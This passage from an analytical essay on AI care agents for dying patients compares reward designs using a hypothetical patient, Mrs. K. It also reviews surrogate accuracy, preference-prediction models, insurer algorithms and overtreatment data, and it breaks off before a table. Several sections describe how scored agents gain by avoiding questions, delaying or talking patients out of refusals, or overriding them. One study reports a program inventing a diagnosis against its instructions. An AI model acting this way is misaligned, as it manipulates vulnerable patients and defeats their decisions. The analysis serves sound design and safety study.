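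Developers could instead have independent staff ask a sample of patients what they want, and score the agent against their answers. That would leave out patients who can't answer. Most deaths in intensive care follow a decision to withhold or stop treatment, and according to *I Wish I Knew*, only a very small fraction of patients there can take part in that decision.

### Making a refusal a limit

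A developer could keep the wellbeing score but forbid the agent from giving any treatment that the patient has validly refused. Once Mrs. K. declines the ventilator, the agent chooses only among courses of care that don't include it. Extra days can't outweigh her refusal, because the agent never compares the two. This design is the closest of the four to her legal position.

But the limit applies only once there is a valid refusal, and until then the agent has as much to lose as before. Suppose Mrs. K. mutters "no more machines" on a bad night, and the agent estimates a 70% chance that she means to refuse a ventilator. If its rule requires 90% certainty, the limit does not yet apply. Asking her would settle the matter, but the agent would lose an average of 77 points (0.7 × 110) by doing so, so it does better by not asking. It would also gain if she were found to lack capacity, since her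 refusal would then no longer be valid.

It would help to reverse the default, so that any possible refusal pauses the treatment until a clinician has spoken to her. This would work for dialysis, which can often wait a few hours, but pausing the heart drug could kill her. Developers would need different defaults for different treatments, and someone with no stake in the score would have to judge her capacity to decide and what she meant.

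The limit also applies only to what she refuses. An agent could respect all her refusals and still never mention hospice, which someone has to arrange for her.

### Stopping the score at the refusal

Another design stops scoring the agent when the patient refuses life-sustaining treatment, so the agent earns no points by putting Mrs. K. on a ventilator against her will.

However, her refusal now ends the agent's scoring, as her death did before. If she accepts the ventilator, the agent receives 120 points. If she refuses on the first day, it receives none, where before it would have received 10 for her two comfortable days. The design therefore increases what the agent gains by preventing a refusal from 110 points to 120. Each day that her refusal is delayed also earns the agent another day's score.

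Developers could close the gap by giving the agent 120 points when the patient refuses, so that it would do equally well either way. At 100 points, though, the agent would gain 20 by talking her out of refusing, and at 140 it would gain 20 by talking a patient who wanted the ventilator into refusing it. To set the right amount, developers would have to forecast how each patient would have fared on the treatment she declined, and nobody could check the forecast after her death.

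The table shows the agent's score for the ventilator decision under each scheme.

| Scoring scheme | She accepts | She refuses and the agent complies | She refuses and the agent overrides her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total wellbeing | 120 | 10 | 120 |
| Total wellbeing, with refusals as a limit | 120 | 10 | Not allowed |
| Score stops at refusal | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Score stops at refusal, with a payment of 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
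| Share of decisions that fit her wishes | 100% | 100% | 0% |

An agent has a reason to change a patient's mind about treatment whenever it scores higher if she accepts than if she refuses. The only measure that removes this reason and also rewards the agent for complying is the share of decisions that follow her recorded wishes. That measure works only while the record is accurate. A compensating reward that offsets the difference in scores makes the agent indifferent to everything, including whether it overrides her, so a developer would have to combine it with a limit on what the agent may do.

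Stopping the score also removes the agent's reward for relieving Mrs. K.'s breathlessness in her last days. A daily comfort score would bring back the incentive to prolong her life. Developers might do better to score something that doesn't grow with time, such as the share of her requests for relief that staff answer within an hour.

Partial refusals are also a problem. Mrs. K. might decline dialysis but want the heart drug until her son arrives. If all scoring stops when she declines dialysis, the agent has no reason to help her live long enough to see him.

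### An agent that only informs

Developers could also limit the agent to explaining the options and leave the decision to Mrs. K. or her surrogate. This would prevent the agent from scheduling dialysis unasked. But if training still rewarded it for her wellbeing, it could raise its reward by influencing her decision through what it told her and when. To remove that incentive, developers would have to reward something that doesn't depend on her choice, such as whether she can explain each option correctly to an independent questioner.

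An agent can shift a decision even when it isn't rewarded for a particular outcome. ACPAgent, the prototype in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, is a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o whose instructions included each person's stated values and latest feedback. The researchers did not train it to prefer any outcome. Fifteen people in Singapore, aged 41 to 68, each considered five scenarios, ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life. They decided whether they would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), then read the agent's recommendation and reasons.

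The researchers report that participants agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 cases (86.7%). In 56 of those, the agent's recommendation matched the participant's own first choice. In the other 9, the participant had first chosen the opposite but said afterwards that the agent's answer fitted what they wanted. Of the 19 cases in which the recommendation differed from the first choice, 13 were ones where the agent recommended CPR to someone who had just declined it. Nine of the 15 participants revised at least one of the general preferences they had entered. The daily activities that mattered to them stayed fairly stable, but their goals of care and the pain or cost they would accept for a longer life varied more.

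The choices were hypothetical, and some of the nine may have just reconsidered a hasty answer. Still, the 86.7% includes people who changed their minds as people the agent understood. If developers rewarded an agent for agreement measured after it gave its advice, it would get the same reward for changing a patient's wish as for following it.

### How well surrogates know a patient's wishes

Mrs. K. can still say what she wants, but if she loses consciousness, every design will depend on someone else's account of her wishes, usually a relative's.

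Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarise their 2006 systematic review of 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in hypothetical situations and their surrogates independently guessed the answers. Across 19,526 paired answers from 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by patients did no better than the next of kin whom the law would appoint. Earlier conversations about treatment didn't help either, and several studies found doctors even less accurate.

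Later work gives similar figures. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists studies in which agreement ranged from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%. The evidence is mixed on whether conversations make surrogates more accurate. In one of the listed studies, with 50 pairs, surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were 29% more accurate on average. But *I Wish I Knew* concludes from other research that these conversations mainly make surrogates less likely to say they don't know, which could mean that surrogates become more confident without learning more about what the patient wants.

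An overall percentage can also hide the errors that lead to overtreatment. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* reports on 200 pairs of patients and surrogates who considered four decisions about treating a stroke. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, surrogates predicted the patient's choice correctly 96% of the time, because almost everyone wanted the drug. Five patients would have refused it, and their surrogates predicted only one of those refusals. A program that answered "yes" for every patient would have been right 97.5% of the time but missed all five refusals.

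The researchers therefore also calculated kappa, which measures agreement after correcting for chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than guessing. Crude agreement across all four decisions was 76.5%, but kappa was 0.18 for the clot-dissolving drug and slightly below zero for one of the other decisions.

Some surrogates do not try to predict what the patient would choose. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study of surrogates, mostly white, educated American women, in which 78% focused more on the patient's wellbeing than on the patient's preferences. An agent that learned its goals from surrogates like these might learn to pursue wellbeing again.

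### Predicting wishes from data

A machine would not have to be very good to match surrogates at predicting what patients want. Shalowitz and colleagues used a rule that every patient wants life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. In the scenarios that allowed a comparison, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates were right 78.4% of the time. They suspect that these scenarios were easier than the rest, since surrogates were right only 68% of the time overall.

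According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, Annette Rid and David Wendler developed the idea into a formal proposal in 2014. Their Patient Preference Predictor would use a large survey about hypothetical illnesses to estimate what a patient would choose, based on the answers of similar people.

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) presents the first such predictor built with machine learning. Its developers used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want CPR. One model used only demographic data, another used information probably available in a hospital record, and a third added richer information about personal preferences. All three were more accurate than the people's own partners, reaching up to 70.6%. That is only slightly above the 68% in the older review, and overall accuracy doesn't show how many refusals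 the models missed.

Critics of the survey method object that it treats a patient as a member of a group. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues therefore proposed a personalised version, the P4, in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024). Developers would fine-tune (further train) a language model on texts by or about one person, such as emails, transcribed conversations with doctors, past treatment decisions and answers to questionnaires. The P4 would predict what treatment the person would choose, how much they would want their family involved, and how certain they were.

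Their example is a 26-year-old woman in a vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. Her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A survey might show that most young women like her would refuse it, while her own writing might suggest that she would want it. The P4 could therefore recommend more or less treatment than the average patient wants. Its developers would train it to reproduce the person's views, whatever they were, rather than to favor survival.

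In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues reply to their critics and say they have not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype of a P4. They cite, as evidence that one is feasible, a study in which a language model with access to interviews predicted people's attitudes and values with about 85% accuracy. They concede that a P4 would be hard to validate. If doctors withhold treatment and the patient dies, nobody can ask the patient whether the prediction was right, and a patient who recovers may not give the answer they would have given before. They would test it mainly on people who still have capacity, using hypothetical scenarios like those in the surrogate studies.

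Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, poses a dilemma for the P4. If Mrs. K. once wrote to her sister that she would never accept dialysis, her family and doctors could read the message themselves. If she never wrote anything relevant, the model would guess from patterns in other people's texts and might present the guess in her style. Fine-tuning also loses information about when she wrote something, to whom, and whether she was joking.

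Marchegiani proposes a program that finds the patient's relevant statements and quotes them with their date and source, sorted by whether they support or oppose the treatment. The program could still mislead by leaving statements out, but the patient's son could check a dated message, which makes it harder to misrecord her wishes.

Evidence from kidney allocation supports some of the doubts. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested whether language models could predict an individual's choices about which patient should receive a kidney. Showing the models 20 of the person's earlier choices improved their predictions little or not at all in any systematic way. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 choices reached 82% accuracy in one version of the task and 76% in the other, so the examples contained useful information. However, the choices concerned other people's treatment, and the models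 saw the examples in their prompts without fine-tuning, so the result is stronger evidence against quick personalisation by prompt than against the P4 itself.

Georg Starke and Ralf Jox object in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots* that respecting a patient's autonomy means understanding the patient's reasons, so even an accurate prediction is not enough. They also doubt that keeping a surrogate in charge would change much, because a surrogate could hardly ignore a predictor that had proved more accurate than families: "De facto, the P4 will decide, not the surrogate." Earp and colleagues point out that Starke and Jox later helped to develop the Swiss predictor.

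The objection about reasons seems weaker when the alternative is a relative who guesses the patient's wishes wrong about a third of the time. The warning about surrogates is more serious for an agent that only informs, because that design depends on the person being free to disagree. The surrogates interviewed for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* thought predictors were a good idea but wanted to decide how to use them.

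A P4 could also pass on another agent's influence. If it learned from Mrs. K.'s conversations with a care agent rewarded for her survival, it would learn wishes that the care agent might already have shaped. This could matter more as the project changes. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* now describes the system as a "patient co-pilot" that learns through structured scenarios how a person's priorities shift, and such a system could talk with patients who are still making their own decisions.

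### Recommending treatment from stated values

After predicting a patient's wish, a system must apply it to the treatment at hand. *Incorporating patient values in large language model recommendations* (Nolan, Balch and colleagues, 2024) used scenarios for 50 simulated patients who had lost capacity and faced an urgent decision. Each patient had five value profiles in different formats, including numerical rankings, questionnaires and free text. A language model identified the treatment in question and recommended what to do, and three experts judged the results.

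The recommendations scored somewhat higher for being medically plausible and reasonable (an average of 3.92 out of 5) than for reflecting the patient's documented values (3.58). The model correctly identified the treatment under discussion in 44 of the 50 scenarios, and a system can't reliably honour a patient's refusal of a treatment it has misidentified. Scores were highest when the values came as short free-text narratives, so a few sentences from Mrs. K. might guide such a system better than a page of rankings. However, the experts judged the recommendations against invented profiles, so no real patient could say whether a recommendation was right.

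A system can also learn the wrong people's values. In *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process*, Thoral, de Metz and colleagues (2026) modelled how intensive-care doctors in two Amsterdam hospitals decide whether to continue life-sustaining treatment. Of the 75 doctors invited, 36 took part. Each considered 25 hypothetical patients and chose whether to continue each patient's treatment, continue it for a trial week, or withdraw it. The resulting model uses 12 factors to show a doctor what percentage of colleagues would probably make each choice. Four of the paper's authors own, co-founded or work for the company that developed the technology.

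The patient's or family's values had a large effect, but age had a larger one. The model estimated that the odds of continuing treatment rather than withdrawing it were about 27 times lower if the patient or family would probably find the expected disability unacceptable. The odds were about 250 times lower for a patient of 85 than for one of 40, though this figure is rough because the model assumes that each 15-year step has the same effect, which did not quite fit the data. With everything else the same, the model would predict less support for continuing to treat an 85-year-old who would accept disability than a 40-year-old who would not.

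For Mrs. K., who is 82 with a failing heart and kidneys, the model would probably lean towards withdrawing treatment. That is what she wants, but the model would probably lean the same way if she wanted to continue it.

The model describes what doctors do, and its developers present it as a way to make the doctors' criteria explicit. They warn that it could reinforce majority opinion and recommend checking it against the views of patients and the public. In similar experiments, members of the public chose to withdraw treatment more often than doctors and nurses did. An agent rewarded for agreeing with doctors could therefore continue treatment that many patients would stop, while ending it too early for some older patients who want it to continue.

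### Asking before the crisis

Asking patients about their goals early enough leaves less to predict. Hospital staff interviewed by Biller-Andorno, Ferrario and colleagues for *AI support for ethical decision-making around resuscitation* said they often made resuscitation decisions under time pressure and knew too little about what patients wanted. Rahman, Cheriyan and colleagues (2026) report in *Exploring the Feasibility and Acceptability of AI-Mediated Serious Illness Conversations* that only 37% of seriously ill older adults say they have talked with a doctor about their values and goals, and that those talks take place 33 days before death on average.

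Rahman and colleagues built a voice program, ED GOAL-AI, to hold these conversations in a hospital emergency department. They fine-tuned a small language model on 500 synthetic conversations based on transcripts of real ones. The program asks five questions, including what a good day looks like and what would matter most if time became short. Its instructions forbid it to diagnose, give a prognosis or recommend treatment. It was trained to conduct a conversation and was not rewarded for the patient's later health, so it has no evident incentive to favor particular answers. A hospital could also start the conversation on a fixed schedule, so that a care agent could not gain by delaying it.

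Fifty-five patients with an average age of 74 tried the program. Twenty qualified because of a serious illness and 35 because of their age. Forty-nine finished the conversation, which took 4.5 minutes on average, and 46 found the program acceptable. Patients rated the program 4.25 out of 5 for making them feel heard and understood, and rated their doctors 4.49. The difference was not statistically significant, but a study this small cannot show that the two are equally good.

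The program once made up a diagnostic statement, despite its instructions, and the researchers had to end the conversation. Two other conversations got stuck on a repeated question. The team traced the technical faults to the way the program stored the conversation and saw no more of them after fixing the storage. Some seriously ill patients became tearful, and the program told them "I completely understand", a phrase that clinicians learn to avoid. Smit Desai, one of the researchers, told Northeastern Global News that the goal is not to replace doctors (*This AI voice assistant could help critically ill patients in end-of-life care*).

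The study measured whether patients would talk to the program, not whether it captured their wishes correctly or changed their treatment. Of its five questions, the one nearest to a treatment decision asks whether patients have discussed what care they would accept with the people closest to them. Mrs. K. could answer all five fully without anyone learning that she refuses dialysis.

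## The view that undertreatment is the greater danger

An agent that prolongs life is the obvious threat to Mrs. K., who has had enough. Disability-rights advocates and critics of health insurers worry more about patients who want to go on living but are old, disabled or expensive to treat. They expect AI systems to end these patients' treatment too early. They can point to software that insurers already use, although none of it is an agent trained to keep a patient well.

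### Who saves when care stops

A company that collects a monthly fee for each living patient gains from longer lives only if the care costs less than the fee. Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, receive a set amount for each member and pay for the member's care out of it. Suppose a plan receives $50 a day for a man recovering in a nursing facility that charges $500. Each extra day costs the plan $450, so 20 more days cost $9,000. An agent trained to raise the plan's margin would learn to get patients like him out early.

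Hospice saves such a plan even more, because traditional Medicare pays for it. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a majority staff report from the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes how some medical reviewers at the insurer Humana objected to suggesting hospice as an alternative when they denied requests for long-term acute care hospitals, the most expensive kind of care after a hospital stay. Humana's medical directors removed the suggestion from the response letters, but it stayed in some training materials. The subcommittee did not report that an algorithm was involved. But an agent rewarded for savings could easily arrive at the same suggestion, and for a patient like Mrs. K. it would even be good advice.

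The best-known dispute about an algorithm concerns nH Predict, UnitedHealth's program for estimating how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, based on similar past patients. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. Potter (2026) writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that the company covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other patients sued in November 2023. They allege that UnitedHealth used the program in place of doctors and threatened to fire employees who departed from its estimates.

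They also allege that the company knew the program was inaccurate, because more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed. That figure covers only appealed denials, so people are wrong to repeat it as a 90% error rate. According to Potter, the complaint puts the share of patients who appealed at about 0.2%, and those patients probably have the strongest cases. Figures for the whole industry are more useful. Potter reports that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million requests in 2023, that patients appealed about 12% of the denials, and that more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. So insurers or outside reviewers reversed roughly one denial in ten, and nobody knows how many of the unchallenged denials were also wrong.

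UnitedHealth gives a very different account in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). It describes nH Predict as a planning aid for stays in nursing facilities. It says its care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, can approve coverage but cannot deny it, and that the doctors who do deny it don't rely on the program. But the company also says that coordinators use the program to help decide when to review whether a patient still qualifies. So even by the company's account, a forecast can influence when someone asks whether the patient should leave. Potter adds that internal documents, first reported by the news site STAT, set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the projected length, or about five hours for a projected stay of 20 days.

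No court has yet decided which account is right. In its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), the federal district court in Minnesota dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. In doing so it assumed the patients' allegations were true, as courts do at this stage. The two surviving claims depend on whether UnitedHealth broke a promise in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) required the company to hand over documents about the program's design, expected savings and the incentives for care coordinators, but not the source code. The order did not settle whether the program decides coverage.

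UnitedHealth denied liability again on 4 September 2026 in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) and pointed out that the court has not certified a class, so the case does not yet cover other patients. In an *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the court had given the patients until 31 December to ask for certification and said it expected the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Those dates may have moved, since the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) of 1 September extended one deadline and required the parties to propose changes to the others.

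The Senate investigators' evidence is firmer because they worked from the insurers' own documents. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for requests for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating parts of the review. When it tested one automated model, reviews got faster and denials went up. According to the company's minutes, the extra denials were based on evidence that earlier reviewers had missed. The subcommittee did not establish how much of the overall rise was due to software.

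CVS, another large insurer, tested a model built to "Maximize Approvals" and found that it threatened profits by approving too many admissions that the company thought it should deny. Whoever pays for a care agent can likewise replace an objective that costs too much.

Most of these patients were recovering, and few of the disputes were about dying. The Guardian's report of May 2025, reprinted in the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2025), is closer to Mrs. K.'s situation. Two current and three former UnitedHealth nurse practitioners told the newspaper that managers pressed them to persuade nursing-home residents to accept DNR orders, even when residents had clearly said they wanted all available treatment. The company also allegedly tracked which homes had few such orders. UnitedHealth denies pressing for them (Becker's Hospital Review, *UnitedHealth pushed nursing homes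 to deter hospital transfers*). In January 2026, US senators Wyden and Warren (2026) wrote to the company about further allegations, including that at least three residents died after it delayed or denied them care.

These allegations are about managers and nurses, but they matter for care agents because the incentive is the reverse of the one described earlier, in which a DNR order lowered the score of an agent rewarded for wellbeing by about 2.4 points. A payer gains from the same order if it avoids a hospital bill. An agent that talked with every resident could also apply the pressure far more consistently than a nurse who dislikes doing it.

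### Low scores for disabled lives

The second worry would remain even if nobody made money. Health economists often measure a treatment's benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where a year in full health counts as 1 and being dead counts as 0. A year with an illness or disability usually falls in between, and researchers commonly set the figure by asking members of the public how bad they think the condition would be.

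The National Council on Disability, an independent US federal agency, objected to this in *Quality-Adjusted Life Years and the Devaluation of Life with Disability* (2019). Suppose a year with a certain disability counts as 0.5. A drug that gives ten more years to someone with that disability adds 5 QALYs, while the same drug adds 10 for someone otherwise in full health. An insurer willing to pay $100,000 per QALY would pay up to $500,000 for the patient with the disability and up to $1 million for the other. The council recommended that Congress prohibit Medicare and Medicaid from using QALYs.

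The scores also depend on who supplies them. People who imagine a disability tend to rate it worse than people who have it. In Harvard Medical School's *Should AI Be Used in End-Of-Life Medical Decisions?*, the bioethicist Rebecca Weintraub Brendel says that some people report a better quality of life a year after a devastating injury than before it, even with quadriplegia. But in a survey of 714 US doctors that Iezzoni and colleagues published in 2021, 82% said that people with significant disabilities have a worse quality of life than other people. An agent that learned to score wellbeing from doctors' ratings would probably learn that opinion too.

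Economists who defend the QALY reply that a treatment for a disability can show a benefit only if life with the disability is scored below 1. If a treatment raises a patient's quality of life from 0.5 to 0.7 for ten years, it adds 2 QALYs. If the patient's life had counted as 1 from the start, the treatment would add none, and an insurer would have no reason to pay for it. These economists also point out that a health system with a limited budget has to compare treatments somehow, and that hidden comparisons are not obviously fairer than open ones.

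The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, a US organization that assesses drug prices, has partly accepted the objection. Alongside QALYs it now reports equal value of life years gained, which counts each added year the same whether or not the patient is disabled. It reports both because the newer measure does not count improvements in the quality of those added years. The US Department of Health and Human Services went further in 2024, issuing a rule against denying or limiting care based on measures that give less value to extending a disabled person's life.

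The economists' reply is strongest when someone is choosing between treatments for many patients, but for an agent that looks after one person, a low score does no harm by itself. If a man who has been paralyzed for years gets 2 points a day from a scale based on public opinion, the agent still earns more when he lives than when he dies. But if developers also subtract 3 points a day to prevent overtreatment, his score falls to −1 and the agent earns more when he dies. If he rated his own days, he might well give them an 8, which would leave 5 after the subtraction.

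Equal scores would protect him but bring back Mrs. K.'s problem. If every day of life counts the same, 60 days in intensive care are worth three times as much as 20 days in hospice, and the agent's score no longer reflects how miserable she is in intensive care.

### Forecasts that help to bring about a death

The third mechanism is a self-fulfilling prediction, which can occur without a payer or a biased score. A doctor or program predicts that a patient will die, and the staff withdraw treatment because of the prediction. The patient then dies, and the record shows the prediction as correct.

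Neurologists have worried for decades that withdrawing treatment makes patients' chances look worse than they are, particularly for patients with bleeding in the brain. Suppose 100 such patients arrive at a hospital in a deep coma, and 60 of them would die even with full treatment. Doctors withdraw treatment from half of them, chosen more or less at random, and all 50 die. Of the 50 who get full treatment, 30 die. A program trained on these records would predict that 80% of such patients die, although only 60% would die with full treatment.

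Now suppose the hospital adopts a rule to withdraw treatment whenever the forecast is above 75%. All of the next 100 patients die, including 40 who would have lived. If the developers retrain the program on the new records, it will forecast death for everyone in the group.

The usual tests of accuracy may not reveal the harm. One common measure is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher forecast risk of death than a randomly chosen survivor, with ties counting as half. If the example also includes 100 milder cases, of whom 20 die both before and after the change, this measure rises from 0.80 before the hospital adopts the rule to about 0.92 afterwards. The program scores higher because it causes 20 more deaths than the old practice did.

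Van Amsterdam and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, showed mathematically that a program can harm patients while still distinguishing high-risk from low-risk patients as well as before, or better. In their main example, doctors withhold radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumors because a program correctly forecasts short survival, although those tumors respond best to radiotherapy. They also examined calibration, which means that about 80% of the patients given an 80% risk of death die. If a program is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, they argue, it probably hasn't changed any decisions that matter. In the brain-bleed example, calibration does get worse, because 100% die instead of 80%. But a developer who saw this might conclude that the program's risk estimates had been too low. The hospital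 needs to know how patients would do with full treatment, and it can't learn that from records made under the rule.

There is evidence that something like this happens without any AI. Becker and colleagues (2001) studied patients with brain hemorrhages and concluded that the level of medical support was the most important factor in their outcomes. Morgenstern and colleagues (2015) followed 109 patients who received full support, with no DNR order, for at least the first five days. A standard severity score predicted that about 50% would die within 30 days, but about 20% did. The study had no comparison group, and its patients may have differed from those used to develop the score, since they or their families had agreed to full treatment. Even so, the gap between predicted and actual deaths is large. US stroke guidelines now suggest waiting until at least the second full day in hospital before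 writing a new DNR order or withdrawing support, unless the patient had already asked for limits.

A brain hemorrhage can also leave survivors severely disabled, and some of the 40 patients in the example might have refused treatment if anyone could have asked them. Waiting for a better forecast means giving those patients treatment they would not have wanted. The delay is easier to justify for someone whose wishes are unknown than for Mrs. K., who has stated hers. A care agent trained on hospital records would learn these forecasts, and it could also learn to withhold treatment from the sickest patients if treatment appeared to make no difference to them in the records.

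### DNR decisions in the pandemic

The Covid-19 pandemic showed that clinicians can also limit treatment on a large scale without asking patients. England's Court of Appeal had already held in the 2014 *Tracey* case that doctors must normally consult a patient before recording a DNR decision, unless doing so would cause the patient harm. In spring 2020, reports spread of DNR decisions being applied to whole groups, such as the residents of a care home or people with learning disabilities.

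The Care Quality Commission, which regulates health and social care in England, published the results of its investigation, *Protect, respect, connect*, in March 2021. Care providers reported 9,679 DNR decisions added for people in their care between March and December 2020. In 508 of these (5.2%), nobody had agreed the decision with the person, a relative or a carer. Of the 2,048 providers that answered, 119 believed that people in their care had been subject to blanket decisions. The regulator also found poor record-keeping, which made it hard to tell whether clinicians had considered each person individually.

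By the providers' own count, staff had discussed about 95% of the decisions with someone. The figures leave out decisions made in hospitals for people who had no care provider, and a discussion can be brief or one-sided. A DNR order rules out only resuscitation, so the figures don't show how many people died because of one. But staff made these decisions without an algorithm or an insurer's profit motive, when they were short of time and expected hospitals to run out of beds. An agent instructed to keep beds free could make the same mistake across thousands of records in an afternoon.

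### How the payer can reverse the error

Some agents can overtreat while others undertreat. With Mrs. K.'s original scores, 60 days of intensive care beat 20 days in hospice by 120 points to 100. Suppose the agent's operator also pays for intensive care and subtracts 1 point a day for the cost, while someone else pays for hospice. Intensive care then earns 60 points, so the agent recommends hospice. Any charge above a third of a point a day would change the recommendation.

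Mrs. K. would welcome the change. Another patient with the same scores might want to live as long as possible, but the agent would recommend hospice to him too. People who fear overtreatment and people who fear undertreatment disagree mainly about which of these agents companies will build, which depends on the objective and on who pays. Both groups object that neither agent considers what the patient decided.

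## How much treatment near death is unwanted, and whether stopping it shortens life

Hospitals give some dying patients treatment they don't want and withhold it from others who do. An agent trained on hospital records would learn from examples of both mistakes. Researchers have measured overtreatment more often than undertreatment, and the figure they cite most is that about a third of patients near death receive treatment that doesn't benefit them. That figure depends on the researchers' judgment of benefit, and it doesn't show how many of the patients wanted the treatment.

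### Counting non-beneficial treatment

*Non-beneficial treatments in hospital at the end of life* (2016), a systematic review led by Magnolia Cardona-Morrell at the University of New South Wales, found that on average 33 to 38% of patients received non-beneficial treatment in their last six months. According to Medical Xpress (2016), the review combined 38 studies covering 1.2 million patients, bereaved relatives and clinicians in ten countries.

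The reviewers looked for what they called objective signs of excess, such as chemotherapy in the last six weeks of life. The rate of resuscitation attempts in patients with advanced disease averaged 28% but ranged from 11% to 90% across studies. Rates of dialysis, transfusions, radiotherapy and life support in terminally ill patients ranged from 7% to 77%.

Some of this treatment may have been good palliative care. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Patients nearing death subject to unnecessary treatments and procedures* notes that antibiotics can control a wound whose smell keeps relatives away, and that radiotherapy can relieve pain. The reviewers also counted some tests on patients with DNR orders, but these orders don't rule out tests. Mrs. K. could have a DNR order and still want the blood tests that help her doctors adjust her heart drug.

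Studies that start from deaths and look backwards also leave out the patients who recovered after the same treatment. Suppose surgeons operate on 100 frail patients, of whom 70 recover and 30 die within six months. A study of the deaths would find 30 operations near the end of life and none of the 70 recoveries. The operations would look pointless, even though each patient had a 70% chance of recovering.

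Clinicians who read patients' charts arrived at a lower figure. *Incidence, duration and cost of futile treatment in end-of-life hospital admissions* (Carter et al., 2017) examined 907 deaths in three Australian hospitals. Two nurses set aside 748 cases in which they were fairly confident that nobody had given futile treatment. Then 55 senior doctors judged the other 159, using a broad definition of "futile" that included any treatment whose burden outweighed its benefit. They found futile treatment in 110 cases, or 12.1% of all deaths, and the rate ranged from 6.0% to 19.6% between hospitals.

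The doctors often disagreed. Five of them reviewed each case independently, and in 74 of the 159 cases fewer than four agreed. Thirty cases still had no clear majority after five more doctors reviewed them, so they went to panels that met in person. Nobody could ask the patients. Futile treatment lasted 15 days on average, but a few very long stays raised that average, and more than half of the patients who received it had three days or less.

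Dutch figures for resuscitation are far lower. *Evaluating quality of care at the end of life* (Oosterveld-Vlug, Heins and colleagues, 2022) used national records of 109,707 people who died in 2017 of illnesses such as cancer, heart disease and dementia. Hospital staff tried to resuscitate 0.9% of them in the last month of life, and 5.3% entered intensive care.

Part of the gap between 0.9% and the review's 28% arises because the Dutch figure includes people who died at home or in nursing homes. Only 32% of the group entered hospital in their last month. As a share of those patients, resuscitation attempts would come to about 2.8%, still a tenth of the review's average. Dutch policy probably explains some of the rest. Dutch nursing homes have their own doctors trained in palliative care, and only 1.8% of Dutch dementia deaths happened in hospital, compared with 25.1% in Belgium.

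The Dutch figure is much higher on a broader measure. *Potentially Inappropriate End of Life Care and Healthcare Costs* used six markers, including admission to intensive care, a hospital stay of more than 14 days and death in hospital. In the Dutch regions it covers, 27.9% of adults who died before a new palliative care programme began had at least one marker, as did 26.5% of those who died afterwards.

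The rate also depends on the period measured. In *Potentially inappropriate care at the end of life in patients with glioblastoma*, a study of 310 people with an aggressive brain tumor, 22% received potentially inappropriate care in their last three months but only 6% in their last 30 days. Most of the difference was chemotherapy given before the final month.

| Source | Who or what determined excess | Share of patients |
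|---|---|---|
| *Non-beneficial treatments in hospital at the end of life* | Researchers' criteria, last six months | 33–38% |
| Carter and colleagues | Nurses and doctors reading charts, final hospital stay | 12.1% |
| *Potentially Inappropriate End of Life Care and Healthcare Costs* | Any of six markers, mostly in the last 30 days | 26.5–27.9% |
| *Potentially inappropriate care at the end of life in patients with glioblastoma* | Any of six markers, last three months / last 30 days | 22% / 6% |
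| Oosterveld-Vlug and colleagues | Attempted resuscitation in hospital only, last 30 days | 0.9% |

None of these measures compares treatment with what the patient wanted. If a developer penalized an agent for the Dutch markers, the agent would lose points whenever a patient died in hospital, even if the patient had asked to stay there.

### Treatment against recorded wishes

Two American studies come closer to measuring unwanted treatment. *A controlled trial to improve care for seriously ill hospitalized patients* (Connors, Dawson and colleagues, 1995) reported on SUPPORT, a project at five teaching hospitals that observed 4,301 patients with life-threatening illnesses in its first phase. When a patient preferred to avoid CPR, only 47% of the physicians knew it. Doctors wrote 46% of DNR orders within two days of death, and 38% of the patients who died had spent at least ten days in intensive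 care.

These figures are three decades old. They show how easily a refusal of CPR could go unrecorded, but not how many patients received CPR they would have refused. *Patient preferences for communication with physicians* found that most seriously ill hospital patients who had not discussed their wishes for care near death did not want to. If a care agent offered everyone a goals-of-care conversation, many patients would therefore decline, and the agent would be wrong to take that as a request for every treatment.

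The stronger evidence is about patients who had put their wishes into a medical order. *Association of Physician Orders for Life-Sustaining Treatment with ICU Admission among Patients* (Lee, Brumback and colleagues, 2020) covers 1,818 people in Washington state who had a POLST form, the portable order described earlier, and who entered hospital in their last six months of life. The table shows what happened during their final hospital stay.

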